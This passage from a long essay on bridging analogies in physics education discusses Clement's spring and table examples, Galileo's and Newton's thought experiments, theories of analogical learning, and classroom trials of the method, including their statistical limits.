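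The expert spent about half an hour trying to rescue the idea of bending, then imagined bending the rod at one point after another until it formed a polygon. A series of polygons with more and more sides would be "a continuous bridge" between the rod and the coil. The expert drew a hexagon and saw that a downward pull on one side would both bend the wire and twist the next side.

A square coil makes the twisting easier to see. Each side acts like a wrench on the one around the corner, so pulling its end down twists the neighbouring piece of wire. The square also solves the problem of the slope, because the bending starts again at each corner instead of building up. In the 1986 paper, Clement credits the square with the discovery. But the transcript in Clement's *Imagistic Simulation in Scientific Model Construction* (2003) shows that the expert got the idea of twisting from the hexagon, then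 moved on to the square to separate the twisting from the bending.

Engineers agree that a coil spring stretches mainly because its wire twists. The comparison with a bending rod had led to the right answer for the wrong reason, and measuring how much further the wide spring stretches would not have exposed the mistake, because bending and twisting both give a factor of eight. Making a coil twice as wide doubles the length of wire that twists, the turning effect of the weight (which now acts at twice the distance), and how far the weight drops for each degree of twist, so the spring stretches 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as far. Doubling the length of a bending rod has the same three effects, with bending in place of twisting. One clue to the mistake was the even spacing of the coils, which bending could not explain.

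After discovering the twisting, the expert was nearly 100 per cent confident in the answer, up from 95. Their confidence that they understood the spring rose much more, from "way way down" to about 80 per cent. Confidence in the answer alone would therefore give little indication that the discovery was important.

The expert later found an argument that a spring can stretch without any bending in the wire. They imagined a spring wound from a tall, flat metal band, which can't bend up and down but can easily twist, and concluded that it would still stretch. *Multiple Levels of Heuristic Reasoning Processes in Scientific Model Construction* (Clement, 2022) explains that this happened in a second interview, after the interviewer had told the expert that measurements show the wire mostly twists and had asked for a further argument.

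Clement chose this expert for close study because their solution was the most productive. The case shows that a bridge can uncover a mechanism the original analogy missed, but not how often bridges do so. Clement describes all these strategies as heuristics, meaning that they are worth trying but not guaranteed to work.

### A thread and a cannonball

Clement also finds bridges in the history of physics. Aristotle claimed that a heavy object falls much faster than a light one. Historians now seriously doubt the legend that Galileo refuted this by dropping things from the tower of Pisa. But Galileo did use a thought experiment, published in 1638, that resembles one the Italian mathematician Giovanni Battista Benedetti published in 1585.

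Two equal weights dropped side by side fall together. If a fine thread joins them, they become a single object twice as heavy as either weight alone. If Aristotle is right that heavier objects fall faster, the tied pair should fall much faster than the separate weights did, but it is hard to believe that a thread could do this. The tied pair is a bridge between two separate weights and one solid lump of the same total weight, and it makes it plausible that all of them fall at the same rate.

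Aristotle's defender has to say at what point two objects joined by the thread become one. Thickening the thread little by little would eventually produce a solid lump, and a large jump in speed seems implausible at any stage. But the argument compares objects built from identical pieces, so it doesn't establish that a lump of wood falls like a lump of lead.

Isaac Newton and Robert Hooke both made the counterintuitive claim that the Moon is falling towards the Earth just as an apple does. As a bridge between the two cases, Newton imagined a cannon firing balls horizontally at higher and higher speeds until one goes into orbit.

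A ball thrown sideways fast enough will orbit the Earth while still falling. Without air resistance, it drops 4.9 metres in the first second, whatever its sideways speed. At 100 metres per second, it travels 100 metres in that time, and the Earth's surface curves away by less than a millimetre over that distance. At 7.9 kilometres per second, the surface curves away by 4.9 metres in the same second, so the ball keeps falling but gets no closer to the ground.

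Only the launch speed changes from case to case, and the Earth's gravity always causes the ball's acceleration. Because the speed can increase smoothly, Clement regards this series of bridges as close to a conserving transformation.

The cannonball analogy doesn't show that the Earth's gravity reaches the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a cannonball circling just above the ground. Newton checked this with a calculation. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it is 60² = 3,600 times weaker at the Moon, so the acceleration there should be 9.8 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. This matches the acceleration that the Moon's orbit requires, which gave Newton evidence for the idea that the bridge had made believable.

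### Plausible but not proved

Clement calls the inference behind all these cases analogical transitivity: A is like C, C is like B, so A is like B. Clement describes it as plausible reasoning that lacks the force of a logical implication.

Some relations carry over with certainty. If A weighs the same as C and C weighs the same as B, then A weighs the same as B. Likeness doesn't work this way, because A could be like C in shape and C like B in material, and then A and B might have nothing in common. This is why the third step of the procedure covers the same relationships as the second.

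Small differences between neighbouring cases can add up, even when all the cases are compared in the same respect. In the chain from the spring to the table, an observer can see the spring give way but not the table. Adding more boards, each slightly thicker than the last, would make neighbouring cases almost identical, but at some point the movement would still stop being visible. The same four cases can therefore form a sound chain for one question and an unsound one for another, so a series of steps that all look safe can lead to a false conclusion.

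For the question about the upward push, Newton's second law guarantees that each step in the chain is valid. But a student who could apply the law confidently would hardly need the chain. Other students have to judge each step by how convincing it seems, and their confidence in the conclusion depends on those judgements.

### When an extra step is worth adding

A bridging case can make an analogy more convincing if the student trusts each smaller step enough. Suppose a student puts the chance that the table behaves like the spring at 0.6. The teacher offers one bridging case, and the student gives each of the two smaller steps a 0.9 chance of holding. If the steps are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails, the chance that both hold is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is higher than the original 0.6.

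With three steps, as in the lesson on the book, the figure is 0.73. With five it is 0.59, slightly below what the student gave the single leap. In general, *n* steps that the student trusts at *q* beat a leap trusted at *p* when

*q*ⁿ > *p*.

If a student trusts a direct leap at 0.6 and each smaller step at 0.9, a chain of up to four steps is more convincing than the leap. Adding bridging cases helps only if it makes each step safe enough to offset the greater number of steps. Gaining anything by splitting a 0.9 step in two, for example, requires a bridging case that leads the student to trust each half at about 0.95 or more.

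The student shouldn't lower their initial confidence of 0.6 because the product is 0.59. The product is the chance that every step holds, and the table could behave like the spring even if one step were faulty. The product is therefore a minimum for the student's confidence. A long chain of doubtful steps adds no support for the conclusion, but it isn't evidence against it.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the lesson on the book doesn't satisfy it. The steps from spring to foam and from foam to board both rely on the idea that anything that gives under a load pushes back, so they hold or fail together. If three steps each have a 0.9 chance of holding and always fail together, the whole chain also has a 0.9 chance of holding. In the worst case, they never fail together, their 0.1 chances of failure add up, and the chain's chance of holding drops to 0.7. For five steps, the range is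 0.5 to 0.9, so how the steps depend on each other can matter as much as how many there are.

The expert with the doughnut became more confident by adding cases, going from 70 per cent to 85 and then to 100. That could not have happened if each case brought an independent risk of error. The same argument about slanted cuts covered both polygons, so the hexagon gave the expert a second chance to check it. In the 2009 paper, Clement sketches a procedure that suits this reasoning better than multiplication does. Each test contributes to a running score of confidence in the analogy, and the reasoner accepts the analogy once the score passes a threshold.

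A figure such as 0.9 also describes one student's trust in a step, and another student may find the same step unconvincing. Kapon and diSessa (2012), in *Reasoning Through Instructional Analogies*, took three high school students through the same bridging sequence on the normal force and compared their responses. They argue that whether a student accepts the analogy depends heavily on what that student already believes about the target.

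## What changes in a learner who accepts the chain

Researchers have proposed three explanations for how the lesson about the book convinces a student that the table pushes up. The student may have noticed that the table and the spring share a pattern of cause and effect, come to picture the table as a very stiff spring, or begun to apply to tables a feel for springy things that they had long before the lesson. Each explanation implies a different reason why another student can go through the same lesson and remain unconvinced.

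### Carrying over a pattern of relations

In her 1983 theory of structure mapping, the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by pairing the objects in the base, and the relations between them, with those in the target. The learner can then use these pairs to infer further objects and relations that the target might contain. Kapon and diSessa consider it arguably the most influential theory of analogical reasoning.

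Applied to the spring and the table, the theory gives the following pairs.

| Hand on spring | Book on table | How the student gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Book | Pairing |
| Spring | Table | Pairing |
| The hand presses on the spring | The book presses on the table | Pairing |
| The spring gets shorter | The table bends or gets thinner | Inference |
| The shortened spring pushes up on the hand | The bent table pushes up on the book | Inference |

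According to the theory, the analogy depends on relations, so it can hold between things that look nothing alike. It therefore doesn't matter that the hand is alive and the book isn't, or that the spring is coiled and the table flat. The theory also accounts for bridging cases. A book on a flexible board is easy to pair with a book on a table because the book is the same and the board looks like a tabletop.

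Gentner and a colleague have suggested that people may judge whether a causal inference is believable in a separate process after the mapping. If so, a student could map everything correctly and still reject the conclusion. But Kapon and diSessa pointed out that no existing model of analogy described in detail how people use their prior knowledge to make this judgement.

### Building a new picture of the table

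Most research on teaching by analogy had assumed that students know little or nothing about the target. In *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, Brown and Clement ask what happens when students think they already understand it. A student who thinks the table is only "in the way" has to give up an explanation that seems to work.

In the tutoring sequence, students compared the book on the table with a book on a hand, then on a spring, then on a flexible board. Brown and Clement drew a preliminary list of four conditions for success from their four tutoring cases, only two of which produced noticeable change.

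1. The student must have a usable anchor.
2. The tutor may need to develop the connection between the anchor and the target explicitly, for example with bridging cases.
3. The student may need to reason through the analogy with a teacher, instead of just reading it or hearing it in a lecture.
4. The student may need to use the analogy to build a new explanatory model of the target, and not just transfer an abstract pattern of relations to it.

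The last condition distinguishes Brown and Clement's account from a pure mapping account. A student could infer from the spring that the table pushes and still picture the table as an inert slab, whereas a student with an explanatory model thinks there is something springy in the table itself. Brown and Clement call such features "candidates for reality", a phrase from the philosopher Rom Harré, meaning that the student thinks they could really be there.

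Their best argument is that, before the lesson, most students' picture of the table doesn't include bending, so it has nothing to match with the spring's shortening. The lesson has to add the bending, and the student has to find it believable.

In later work, Brown suggested how this could change what feels right to a student. People have very general intuitions about causes, such as that some things are agents, which start events, while others are only acted on. A student who comes to picture the table as springy can start to see it as an agent, so the student's unchanged intuition about agents now applies to the table.

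If this is right, convinced students should talk about the table bending or its parts squashing together, and should explain floors and walls the same way. Two successes and two failures can suggest conditions like these but can't establish them, because the students may have differed in other ways that mattered.

### Using an old intuition in a new place

DiSessa's account gives more weight to what the student knew before the lesson. A phenomenological primitive, or p-prim, is a small piece of intuitive knowledge that people get from dealing with the physical world and that seems to need no explanation. One p-prim is that more effort brings more effect and more resistance brings less. Someone who pushes a heavy box harder to get it moving doesn't wonder why this works. People don't store p-prims as sentences and often find them hard to put into words.

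Four p-prims matter most for the book on the table:

- Supporting: a strong or stable object keeps whatever rests on it from falling, without exerting a force.
- Springiness: an object that has changed shape under a load pushes back.
- Dynamic balance: two opposing forces or influences cancel each other out.
- Rigidity: solid objects keep their shape.

On this account, a student already knows that springy things push back, and has to start seeing the table as springy rather than as merely supporting things. DiSessa holds that learning consists largely of changes in how easily a situation brings a p-prim to mind and how well the p-prim survives further thought.

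If students trust different p-prims to different degrees, the same sequence should convince some and not others. A student should also become convinced of one case after another, rather than all at once.

### Three students and one sequence

Kapon and diSessa looked for such differences by interviewing six students and analysing three of the interviews in detail. They left out a younger student interviewed in another language, one who had studied Newtonian mechanics on a summer course, and one who kept looking to the interviewer for the right answer. The other three, whom they call Jacob, Sara and Adam, were good students in their mid-teens who had not taken physics at school.

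Kapon and diSessa extended Brown and Clement's sequence. They hung a fishing weight from a soft spring and then from a very firm one, to suggest that some changes are too small to see. They then introduced a model of solids in which the bonds between molecules behave like springs. Finally, they asked about other cases, including a weight hanging from a rope and a book pressed against a wall, assuming that students who really accept an explanation will use it elsewhere without prompting. The students handled real objects, and the interviewer asked them to change their minds only if they were truly convinced.

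Jacob first said that the table's particles are packed too tightly for the book to get through. He didn't decide that his own hand exerts a force on a book until the interviewer had piled several books on his hand. He then said the table was doing the same thing as his hand, and that he hadn't thought of it as exerting a force because it has no muscles. He didn't know how an inanimate table could push, but was sure the idea would make more sense "at a more in-depth level". He said this seven minutes into the interview, before he had seen the spring or the flexible board.

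Jacob thought of the mechanism much later. After comparing the soft and firm springs, he said that the firm one might be stretching too little to see. A few minutes later, he suggested that the table's atoms might be compressing, before the interviewer had mentioned the molecular model. When she did, he accepted it immediately and then applied it to the rope without being asked.

Sara immediately said that her hand exerted a force, because she was using her muscles. The table had no muscles and wasn't moving, so she thought it exerted none. But she was certain that the spring pushed back, because it "naturally wants to be in this position". After touching the flexible board, she said, to her own surprise, that the table might push too. She explained that the spring can exert a force even though it is inanimate.

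She wavered after that, suggesting at one point that the table uses a force from somewhere else. Comparing the soft and firm springs led her to accept that the table might deform "on a really small scale". From then on, she treated walls and ropes as springy and drew the bonds in the rope as little springs.

Adam felt his hand pushing on the book and thought the table should do the same, but he couldn't see how a table could push. Jacob hadn't seen how either, but he had assumed there was an explanation. Adam instead doubted the force because he couldn't explain it. He worked out that a spring absorbs energy when someone squashes it and returns the energy when they let go, and he applied this to the flexible board as well. But he couldn't see how the table would absorb any energy, even if it bent invisibly. When the interviewer described the springlike bonds, Adam asked whether they were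 still talking about a solid.

Adam understood the molecular model and could use it to give an excellent explanation of the table's push when asked, but he never used it on his own initiative. When asked how the floor could exert a force, he pointed out that the carpet is springy. He ended the interview amused that a high school student couldn't fully explain why a book doesn't fall through a desk.

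Yet after hearing about the model, Adam said that the table must exert some sort of force, or the book would fall through it. He said much the same of the wall and the rope. If someone had then asked him Clement's survey question, whether the table pushes up on the book, he would probably have given the same correct answer as Jacob and Sara. But unlike them, he had no explanation that made sense to him.

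### Strength and fit

Some of the ideas that the students took for granted were not p-prims. For example, children learn that "gravity pulls things downwards" in words from other people. Kapon and diSessa therefore use a broader term, explanatory primitive, for any piece of knowledge, including a p-prim, that a student treats as needing no further explanation. All three students also used the primitive that a force requires an agent.

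Kapon and diSessa distinguish a primitive's intrinsic priority, which is how much a student trusts it in general, from its contextual priority, which is how well it seems to fit the case at hand. An analogy succeeds if it brings to mind primitives that the student trusts and that seem to fit the target better than rival primitives do.

Sara trusted springiness from the start, and the two hanging springs helped her see how it could fit a table. Jacob trusted dynamic balance so much that he accepted the force before he had found an agent to exert it. He later found the agent in springiness, which he trusted more because it explained something he already believed. Adam insisted on an agent but did not find springiness obvious even in springs, and he asked how a spring could "know" its natural length. He also thought of the table as completely rigid, which ruled out the only way he could imagine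 it pushing.

Adam understood that the table was supposed to relate to the flexible board as the firm spring did to the soft one, and he could describe how the molecular model would apply to the table, but he didn't believe that it did. His refusal is therefore hard to explain as a failure of mapping.

He also had a good objection. If the springlike bonds are meant to explain why springs push back, it is circular to say that the bonds push back because they are like springs. Kapon and diSessa agree, and suggest explaining the bonds by forces that depend only on distance. Roughly speaking, two neighbouring atoms in a solid attract each other when they are slightly too far apart and repel each other when they are slightly too close. In between is a distance *d* at which the net force is zero. If the book squeezes the atoms together by a small amount *x*, they repel each other with a force of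 about

*F* = *kx*,

which is Hooke's law again. The force depends on how far apart the atoms are now, so they don't have to "know" the distance they are returning to.

Another suggestion is to show Adam that the table bends. Minstrell demonstrated the bending by reflecting a laser beam off a table and putting heavy objects on it, which slightly changed the angle of the reflected beam.

Kapon and diSessa's model fits the three students well, but they developed it from interviews with those same students. They criticise Brown and Clement's phrase "candidate for reality" for only describing what students do. The same criticism could apply to their own notion of priority, since they infer how much a student trusts a primitive partly from what the student accepts. Their best reply is that Jacob and Sara relied on springiness in other cases before they heard about the molecular model, and a preference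 students show in one case can help explain what they accept in another.

The interviews can be read in other ways. Kapon and diSessa admit that Adam may have been relying on the idea that things are as they appear, not on rigidity. The students also saw the objects in different orders (Jacob saw the flexible board before the spring, and Sara saw it after), which could explain some of the differences between them.

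### Ideas that get in many students' way

Kapon and diSessa focused on how students differ. *Examining the Effect of Bridging Analogies on Understanding the Concept of Force*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, also looks for what students have in common. It contrasts knowledge in pieces, the view behind p-prims, with the view that students' ideas form a coherent, theory-like structure. Researchers who hold the coherent-structure view have tended to assume that bridging analogies affect all students in the same way.

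The study used one-to-one teaching interviews with ten students, five from middle school and five from high school, who worked through a bridging sequence on the normal force. The students reasoned differently, but four ideas repeatedly interfered with their reasoning: support, solidity, agency, and the idea that unsupported objects fall. The thesis traces these ideas to infancy and finds that they remain active even after physics lessons. The claim about infancy depends on other research, such as studies of babies' responses to falling objects, which Kapon and diSessa cite.

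To a student who holds these ideas, the book doesn't fall because the table supports it, and it can't pass through the table because both are solid. The table isn't an agent, so the student thinks it isn't doing anything. These ideas are an obstacle because they explain, without an upward force, why the book stays where it is, so the student has no obvious reason to look for one.

But a student does not always have to abandon an idea that gets in the way. Jacob and Sara both continued to believe that a force requires an agent. Once they could see springiness as the agent, they accepted the table's push more fully, and their belief then supported the correct answer. This is close to what Brown meant by an intuition finding a new focus, and it fits Smith and colleagues' argument that misconceptions grow out of useful knowledge.

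### Does "connectivity" unite the theories?

MacMillan's (2010) Scottish thesis, *The use of bridging analogies in encouraging conceptual change*, offers a way to reconcile these accounts. MacMillan interviewed 60 physics students aged 16 to 18 as they worked through bridging sequences on momentum and kinetic energy. MacMillan proposes that conceptual change is essentially a matter of making connections, a principle the thesis calls connectivity. Learners change their minds when they can connect a new idea with something they already think or have experienced, which requires the two to seem close enough. If they can't make a strong enough connection, they keep their current explanation or go back to an earlier one.

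MacMillan coded the transcripts for the kinds of change that various theories describe. Students connected their new thinking with one of the analogies 89 times, and with their existing ideas 56 times. Brown and Clement's model construction appeared 71 times, and a kind of change from diSessa's theory appeared 72 times. MacMillan found the definitions very similar and often coded the same remark under several theories, so these counts don't show that both theories are right.

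MacMillan rejects part of diSessa's account because the students arrived with an explanation for each situation and refined it, instead of assembling one from fragments, and most of them could carry ideas from one analogy to another. DiSessa has replied to this kind of argument that a person can reason coherently about one situation and quite differently about others. Adam, for instance, gave a consistent account of springs and boards but didn't extend it to the table. Interviews that keep returning to a single target are not a good test of diSessa's claim.

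Of the 60 students, 37 went back and forth between competing explanations, often without realising it until the interviewer asked what they were thinking. A student who returned to an old answer may have understood the new one and still been comparing the two. Kapon and diSessa describe a similar competition between primitives, in a smaller group of students and on a different topic.

Connectivity can't be tested as a theory unless someone measures the strength of the connection beforehand. Otherwise, if a student accepts the analogy, they must have made a connection, and if they reject it, the connection must have been too weak. Adam saw the connection clearly and still wasn't convinced. MacMillan could say the connection wasn't strong enough, but would then need to explain why. Kapon and diSessa at least try to explain this with their account of rigidity and springiness.

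MacMillan considers the objection that analogies make connections almost inevitable, and replies that the students were free to draw their own conclusions. That is a fair defence against the charge of leading them to an answer. But the interviewer regularly asked how the cases were similar and different, so the many connections in the transcripts are unsurprising.

### What the accounts disagree about

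Much of the apparent disagreement is about emphasis. Kapon and diSessa present their model as an addition to structure mapping, and they saw signs of mapping in what their students said. Brown and Clement think a student needs a new picture of the table, while diSessa thinks the student extends an old intuition about springs. Jacob did both. He applied the same idea of springiness to the table as to the spring, and he brought up compressing atoms, which was new to the conversation.

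One disagreement is over whether a student who understands the analogy will accept its conclusion. Adam understood it and did not, so understanding doesn't always lead to acceptance, but a study of three people can't show how common such students are. A researcher could ask a large group to explain how the spring corresponds to the table, and ask separately whether they believe the table is springy. If acceptance comes mainly from mapping the spring onto the table, few students should explain the correspondence correctly and still reject the conclusion.

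The accounts also differ on whether the student has to picture a mechanism. Jacob accepted that the table pushes, and about 25 minutes later he described how it could, so an explanatory model isn't necessary for everyone. Brown and Clement said only that students "may" need one, which is consistent with Jacob's case. Adam's main difficulty was the lack of a convincing mechanism. Asking about a rope or a bare floor, and waiting to see what explanation the student offers, would distinguish him from the other two, but asking only whether the table pushes would not.

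Kapon and diSessa's model can be used to predict, before the lesson, which students are likely to accept the springy table. A researcher could ask students why a spring returns to its natural length and whether a steel ball or a pane of glass can bend at all. Students who find the spring's behaviour obvious and think that even steel gives a little should accept the springy table more often than students who answer like Adam. For those who don't accept it, the two remedies could show which primitive is responsible. If a student only doubts that the table can bend, seeing the laser beam move should be enough, but a student who doubts that anything springs back by itself would also need the explanation about atoms.

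## How well the method works in lessons and tutoring

Jacob, Sara and Adam all worked through much the same chain of cases, so their interviews can't show whether a chain teaches better than an ordinary explanation. Testing this requires giving similar students different explanations and comparing the results. Brown and Clement did this on a small scale with written explanations, and the Massachusetts group did it on a larger scale in high school classes. Both comparisons favoured bridging, by a very wide margin in the classes. Results from outside the group are more mixed.

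### Written explanations

Brown and Clement (1987), in *Overcoming Misconceptions in Mechanics*, interviewed 21 high school students who had never studied physics. The researchers divided the 14 who said that a table does not push up on a book into two matched groups. Each student thought aloud while working through a written explanation. One group's explanation used a connected series of bridging cases, and the other group's used the more common method of teaching by example.

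Afterwards the bridging group did significantly better on the question about the table. They also did better on transfer problems, which ask students to apply an idea to situations they have not studied, and they rated their explanation as more understandable and believable.

Both groups learned from a written text, so a better teacher or a livelier class discussion can't account for the difference. But the study had only 14 students. If each group had seven, and all seven in the bridging group got a yes-or-no question right, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if at most two of the other seven got it right. Only a very large difference can be significant in a study this small, and significant results from small studies tend to overstate the real effect because chance has often enlarged the difference. The study also provides little evidence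 about how long the students remembered what they had read.

Brown (1992), in *Using examples and analogies to remediate misconceptions in physics*, concluded that presenting a principle with supporting examples may not work when students hold a misconception. Brown and Clement had suggested that this may be because students are not convinced by an example their teacher finds compelling, or are convinced by it but don't see how it relates to the target. A textbook might mention, for instance, that the floor pushes up on your feet, but a student who thinks floors are merely in the way will doubt this as much as they doubt that the table pushes up.

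Brown (1994), in *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models*, gave a written bridging explanation to 40 high school students who had denied that a table pushes up on an object resting on it. The students' written answers to questions along the way supported Brown and Clement's earlier suggestions that students may need bridging cases before they accept an analogy, and may need to picture the table as springy on a microscopic scale.

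The study had 40 students, ten times as many as the 1989 tutoring cases, and they wrote down their answers, which made an interviewer's tone of voice less likely to influence them. But all 40 read a bridging explanation, so the study is evidence about how students respond to a chain of analogies. It can't show whether they would have learned more from something else.

### The Massachusetts classroom trial

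The Massachusetts group wrote five lessons on three topics: normal forces, friction, and Newton's third law for moving objects. Two teachers taught them to 82 students in five classes at one high school, as part of the ordinary physics course, over about five months. The comparison group was 50 students in four classes at two other schools, where two other teachers taught their normal course.

All the students took the same multiple-choice test twice, about six months apart. The second test came two months after the last of the new lessons, so students had to remember what they had learned. Clement first reported the results in 1987.

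| Topic | Bridging classes, before | Bridging classes, after | Comparison classes, before | Comparison classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal forces | 18.8% | 80.5% | 19.0% | 43.0% |
| Friction | 27.5% | 68.0% | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Third law, moving objects | 18.7% | 75.0% | 21.0% | 23.7% |

Both groups started at just under 30 per cent on the whole test. The bridging classes finished at 76.6 per cent and the comparison classes at 42.1. Their average gains differed by more than two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual students' gains varied). If the gains followed a bell curve, about 98 per cent of the comparison students improved less than the average student in the bridging classes. The result is impressive, but so few teaching methods have effects near that size that the trial also deserves close scrutiny.

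The advantage was largest on the topics where ordinary teaching helped least. The comparison classes improved by 24 percentage points on normal forces but by less than 3 on Newton's third law. The same test included the questions about the floor lamp and the bowling ball, on which the results of ordinary teaching were just as uneven. A teacher whose students already accept that floors push will gain less from a chain of springs and boards than a teacher whose students are stuck on collisions.

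Clement's later paper, *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions* (1993), reports less dramatic figures. In Stephens and Clement's summary, the bridging classes went from 24.7 to 79.2 per cent on normal forces, a gain of about 54.5 points, while the comparison classes gained 28.2. On the third law, the bridging classes went from 26.0 to 70.2 per cent, a gain of 44.2 points, while the comparison classes gained 14.5.

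The bridging classes' advantage is then about 26 points for normal forces and 30 for the third law, compared with 38 and 54 in the 1987 figures. Clement may have included different classes or grouped the questions differently. The bridging classes' final scores are only slightly lower, so most of the change comes from their higher starting scores and the comparison classes' larger gains. For friction, the advantage is 28 points in the 1987 figures.

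### Could the classes have differed anyway?

Students and classes were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of teaching, and Clement acknowledged that the groups were only roughly matched. The equal starting scores make it unlikely that the bridging classes knew more physics to begin with, but the students in those classes could still have been faster learners.

Clement also compared the 46 students in the standard-level bridging classes with the 23 students at a comparison school that, unlike the other two schools, did not separate honours and standard students. The bridging students had a teacher who was fairly new to physics, while the comparison students had one with a reputation as a master teacher. The bridging students started slightly behind, at 25.4 per cent against 27.2, but finished far ahead, at 71.7 per cent against 43.5. Teacher experience and a stronger intake are therefore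 unlikely to explain the bridging students' larger gain.

The teachers' enthusiasm is harder to rule out as a cause of the results. All the teachers who tried out the curriculum were on the team that designed the lessons, so the two in the trial probably were too. Teachers who helped write a lesson know what each step is for and badly want it to work, so teachers who have only the printed curriculum may not get the same results.

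The statistics also treat the 132 students as if each were a separate piece of evidence. In fact they sat in nine classes, and students in the same class share a teacher and the same good or bad discussions. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in gains came from differences between classes. With about 15 students in each class, the effective size of the sample shrinks by a factor of

1 + (15 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.8.

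Dividing Clement's test statistic of 12.7 by the square root of that factor gives about 6.5, a result that chance would still hardly ever produce. But no correction of this kind can account for all the bridging classes being in one school and all the comparison classes in others. If something else about that school helped its students, that help would appear as an effect of the lessons.

The researchers aimed the test at the same misconceptions as the lessons, so the bridging classes had spent hours discussing the kinds of question it contained. Some problems were much like those in the lessons, and others were less similar. Clement reported that the bridging classes did not score highly on every transfer problem. A multiple-choice test also can't distinguish a student like Jacob from one like Adam, to whom the table's push never made sense. Clement recommended interviews for a more accurate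 picture of students' understanding.

### The other things in the lessons

Even if the lessons caused the gains, the gains may have come from something other than the chain of cases. In the lesson on normal forces, the class also argues about why each case is or isn't like the spring and the table, while the teacher withholds their opinion until near the end. The teacher then presents the model of springlike bonds between atoms, and the lesson ends with a demonstration that desks bend.

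In the demonstration, the teacher reflects a beam of light off the desk onto a wall, then stands on the desk, and the spot of light moves down. This is a discrepant event, a demonstration whose result contradicts what students expect, at least for those who think of the desk as rigid.

The beam works as a magnifier. When a reflecting surface tilts by a small angle *θ*, the reflected beam turns by 2*θ*, so on a wall at distance *L* the spot moves by about

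2*θL*.

If the desk tilts by a thousandth of a radian (about 0.06 degrees) where the light hits it, the spot on a wall 5 metres away moves by 2 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.01 metres, or 1 centimetre. That movement is easy to see from the back of a classroom, although nobody could see the desk itself tilt.

A 1-kilogram book weighs about a seventieth as much as a 70-kilogram teacher, so by Hooke's law it would move the spot by only about 0.14 millimetres, too little for the class to see. Students have to reason that if the desk bends a little under a person, it must bend a tiny bit under a book, which is the same sort of step as going from the flexible board to the table. They also have to connect bending with pushing. Someone who didn't already believe that bent things push back could watch the spot move and conclude only that desks are weaker than they look.

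The demonstration in the third-law lessons is more direct. One student rides on a cart and collides with another student on a stationary cart, each holding a bathroom scale to take the impact. Before the collisions, the class predicts whether one scale will consistently show more than the other. The readings are rough, but over several collisions they support the idea that the forces are equal. A student could learn the right answer from the scales alone, without accepting the lesson's explanation about springs. The bridging classes also had their biggest advantage on this topic in the 1987 figures.

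The friction lesson starts with a puck sliding across a floor. Many students leave out friction, or say that it has no particular direction or points downwards. The teacher begins the chain of analogies with one bristle dragging against another, moves on to two whole brushes, and then has students picture the floor and the puck as very rough surfaces under a microscope. In the demonstration, a ruler presses a book against a wall, and students have to give the direction of the force that holds the book up.

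Some evidence suggests that the bridging cases matter in their own right. Clement noticed that the flexible board usually provoked the most discussion, and that a number of students changed their minds at that point, about 35 minutes into the lesson, before they had heard about the atoms or seen the light beam move. The comparison of written explanations also supports this, since its participants had no classmates to argue with.

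The effect of the chain is harder to separate from the effect of the arguments it starts. On the videotapes, students came up with their own analogies, extreme cases and sometimes bridging cases. A good question about almost anything might get a class arguing, and students who argue about physics for most of an hour may learn more than students who take notes. But Clement also found that discussions of the same lesson ranged unpredictably from very exciting to dull. If discussion is the main cause of the gains, the classes with dull discussions should have gained much less, which would be easy to check by comparing the classes.

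Clement credits more than the chain of analogies for the lessons' results. In the 1993 article, Clement argues that the lessons are more complicated than a simple model of learning by analogy would suggest, and discusses problem solving, demonstrations, group laboratory work and whole-class discussion alongside the analogies. A physics teacher can use all of these together and hardly needs to know which ones work, but this matters much more to anyone who wants to use chains of cases elsewhere. A debater trying to convince a judge in writing, for example, can describe the flexible board and the springy atoms but can't perform the classroom demonstrations.

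### Better in the long run?

In a 2005 British thesis (put online in 2011), Nelmes tried bridging analogies in several school topics and found that conventional teaching gave better results in the short term. Nelmes says only that bridging may have been better at helping pupils retain the ideas.

The two findings could both be true, and they would fit Clement's trial, where students took the final test two months after the last lesson. A pupil whose teacher tells them that tables push up on objects can repeat it the next day, but a pupil who spent the lesson arguing about springs and boards may still be undecided. A few months later, the first pupil may have gone back to thinking that the table is just in the way, while the second remembers why that is wrong. If so, a test the day after the lesson would understate how well bridging works.

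The results may also differ because the researchers compared bridging with different kinds of lessons. Clement's comparison classes followed their normal course, which may have spent little time on whether a table pushes at all. If Nelmes's conventional lessons covered exactly the same questions as the bridging lessons, they were a stricter test of bridging. Part of the Massachusetts advantage would then come from spending time on a question that most courses skip, and a good conventional lesson on that question might produce some of the same benefit.

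Nelmes also tried a quicker approach based on diSessa's p-prims. The teacher introduced an analogy so subtly that pupils didn't realise they had met one, rather than telling them about it and discussing it. The aim was to strengthen the right piece of intuitive knowledge by repeatedly bringing it to mind.

In Nelmes's study, the scientific explanation generally came to make more sense to pupils given hidden analogies, though they didn't know why they had become surer of it. In the comparison groups, it sometimes came to make less sense. But the benefit of the hidden analogies was short-lived. Nelmes concluded that pupils need to understand an idea for it to last, and that teaching bridging analogies openly may achieve this better.

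Camp and Clement ask students to rate how much sense an answer makes, but a student may give a higher rating without knowing why. Nelmes's pupils reported that the answer made more sense, yet they couldn't say what had changed. The explanation happened to be correct in their case, but pupils who can't tell why they became more confident can't check whether the reason is a good one.

### Trials by other researchers

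In Turkey, two instructors compared bridging with traditional teaching in university classes on Newton's third law. Unlike the Massachusetts group, they randomly assigned whole classes to the two methods. The teaching lasted three weeks. Bridging reduced students' misconceptions significantly more than traditional teaching, but made no significant difference to their attitudes towards the subject. One of the instructors was the researcher, whose enthusiasm could still have affected the results. The final tests took place at the end of the three weeks, so they did not measure retention. Random assignment is also less effective with a handful of classes than with a hundred students, because one unusually strong class can skew the result.

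James and Scharmann (2007), in *Using Analogies to Improve the Teaching Performance of Preservice Teachers*, report a striking gain from very little teaching. The study involved 45 future primary school teachers in two existing sections of a course on teaching science. In one section, a researcher gave two five-minute demonstrations of how to teach Newton's third law by analogy. The first compared an ordinary tug of war with one in which a student sits on a cart, and the second compared a rocket to a gun. Neither demonstration used a chain of bridging cases.

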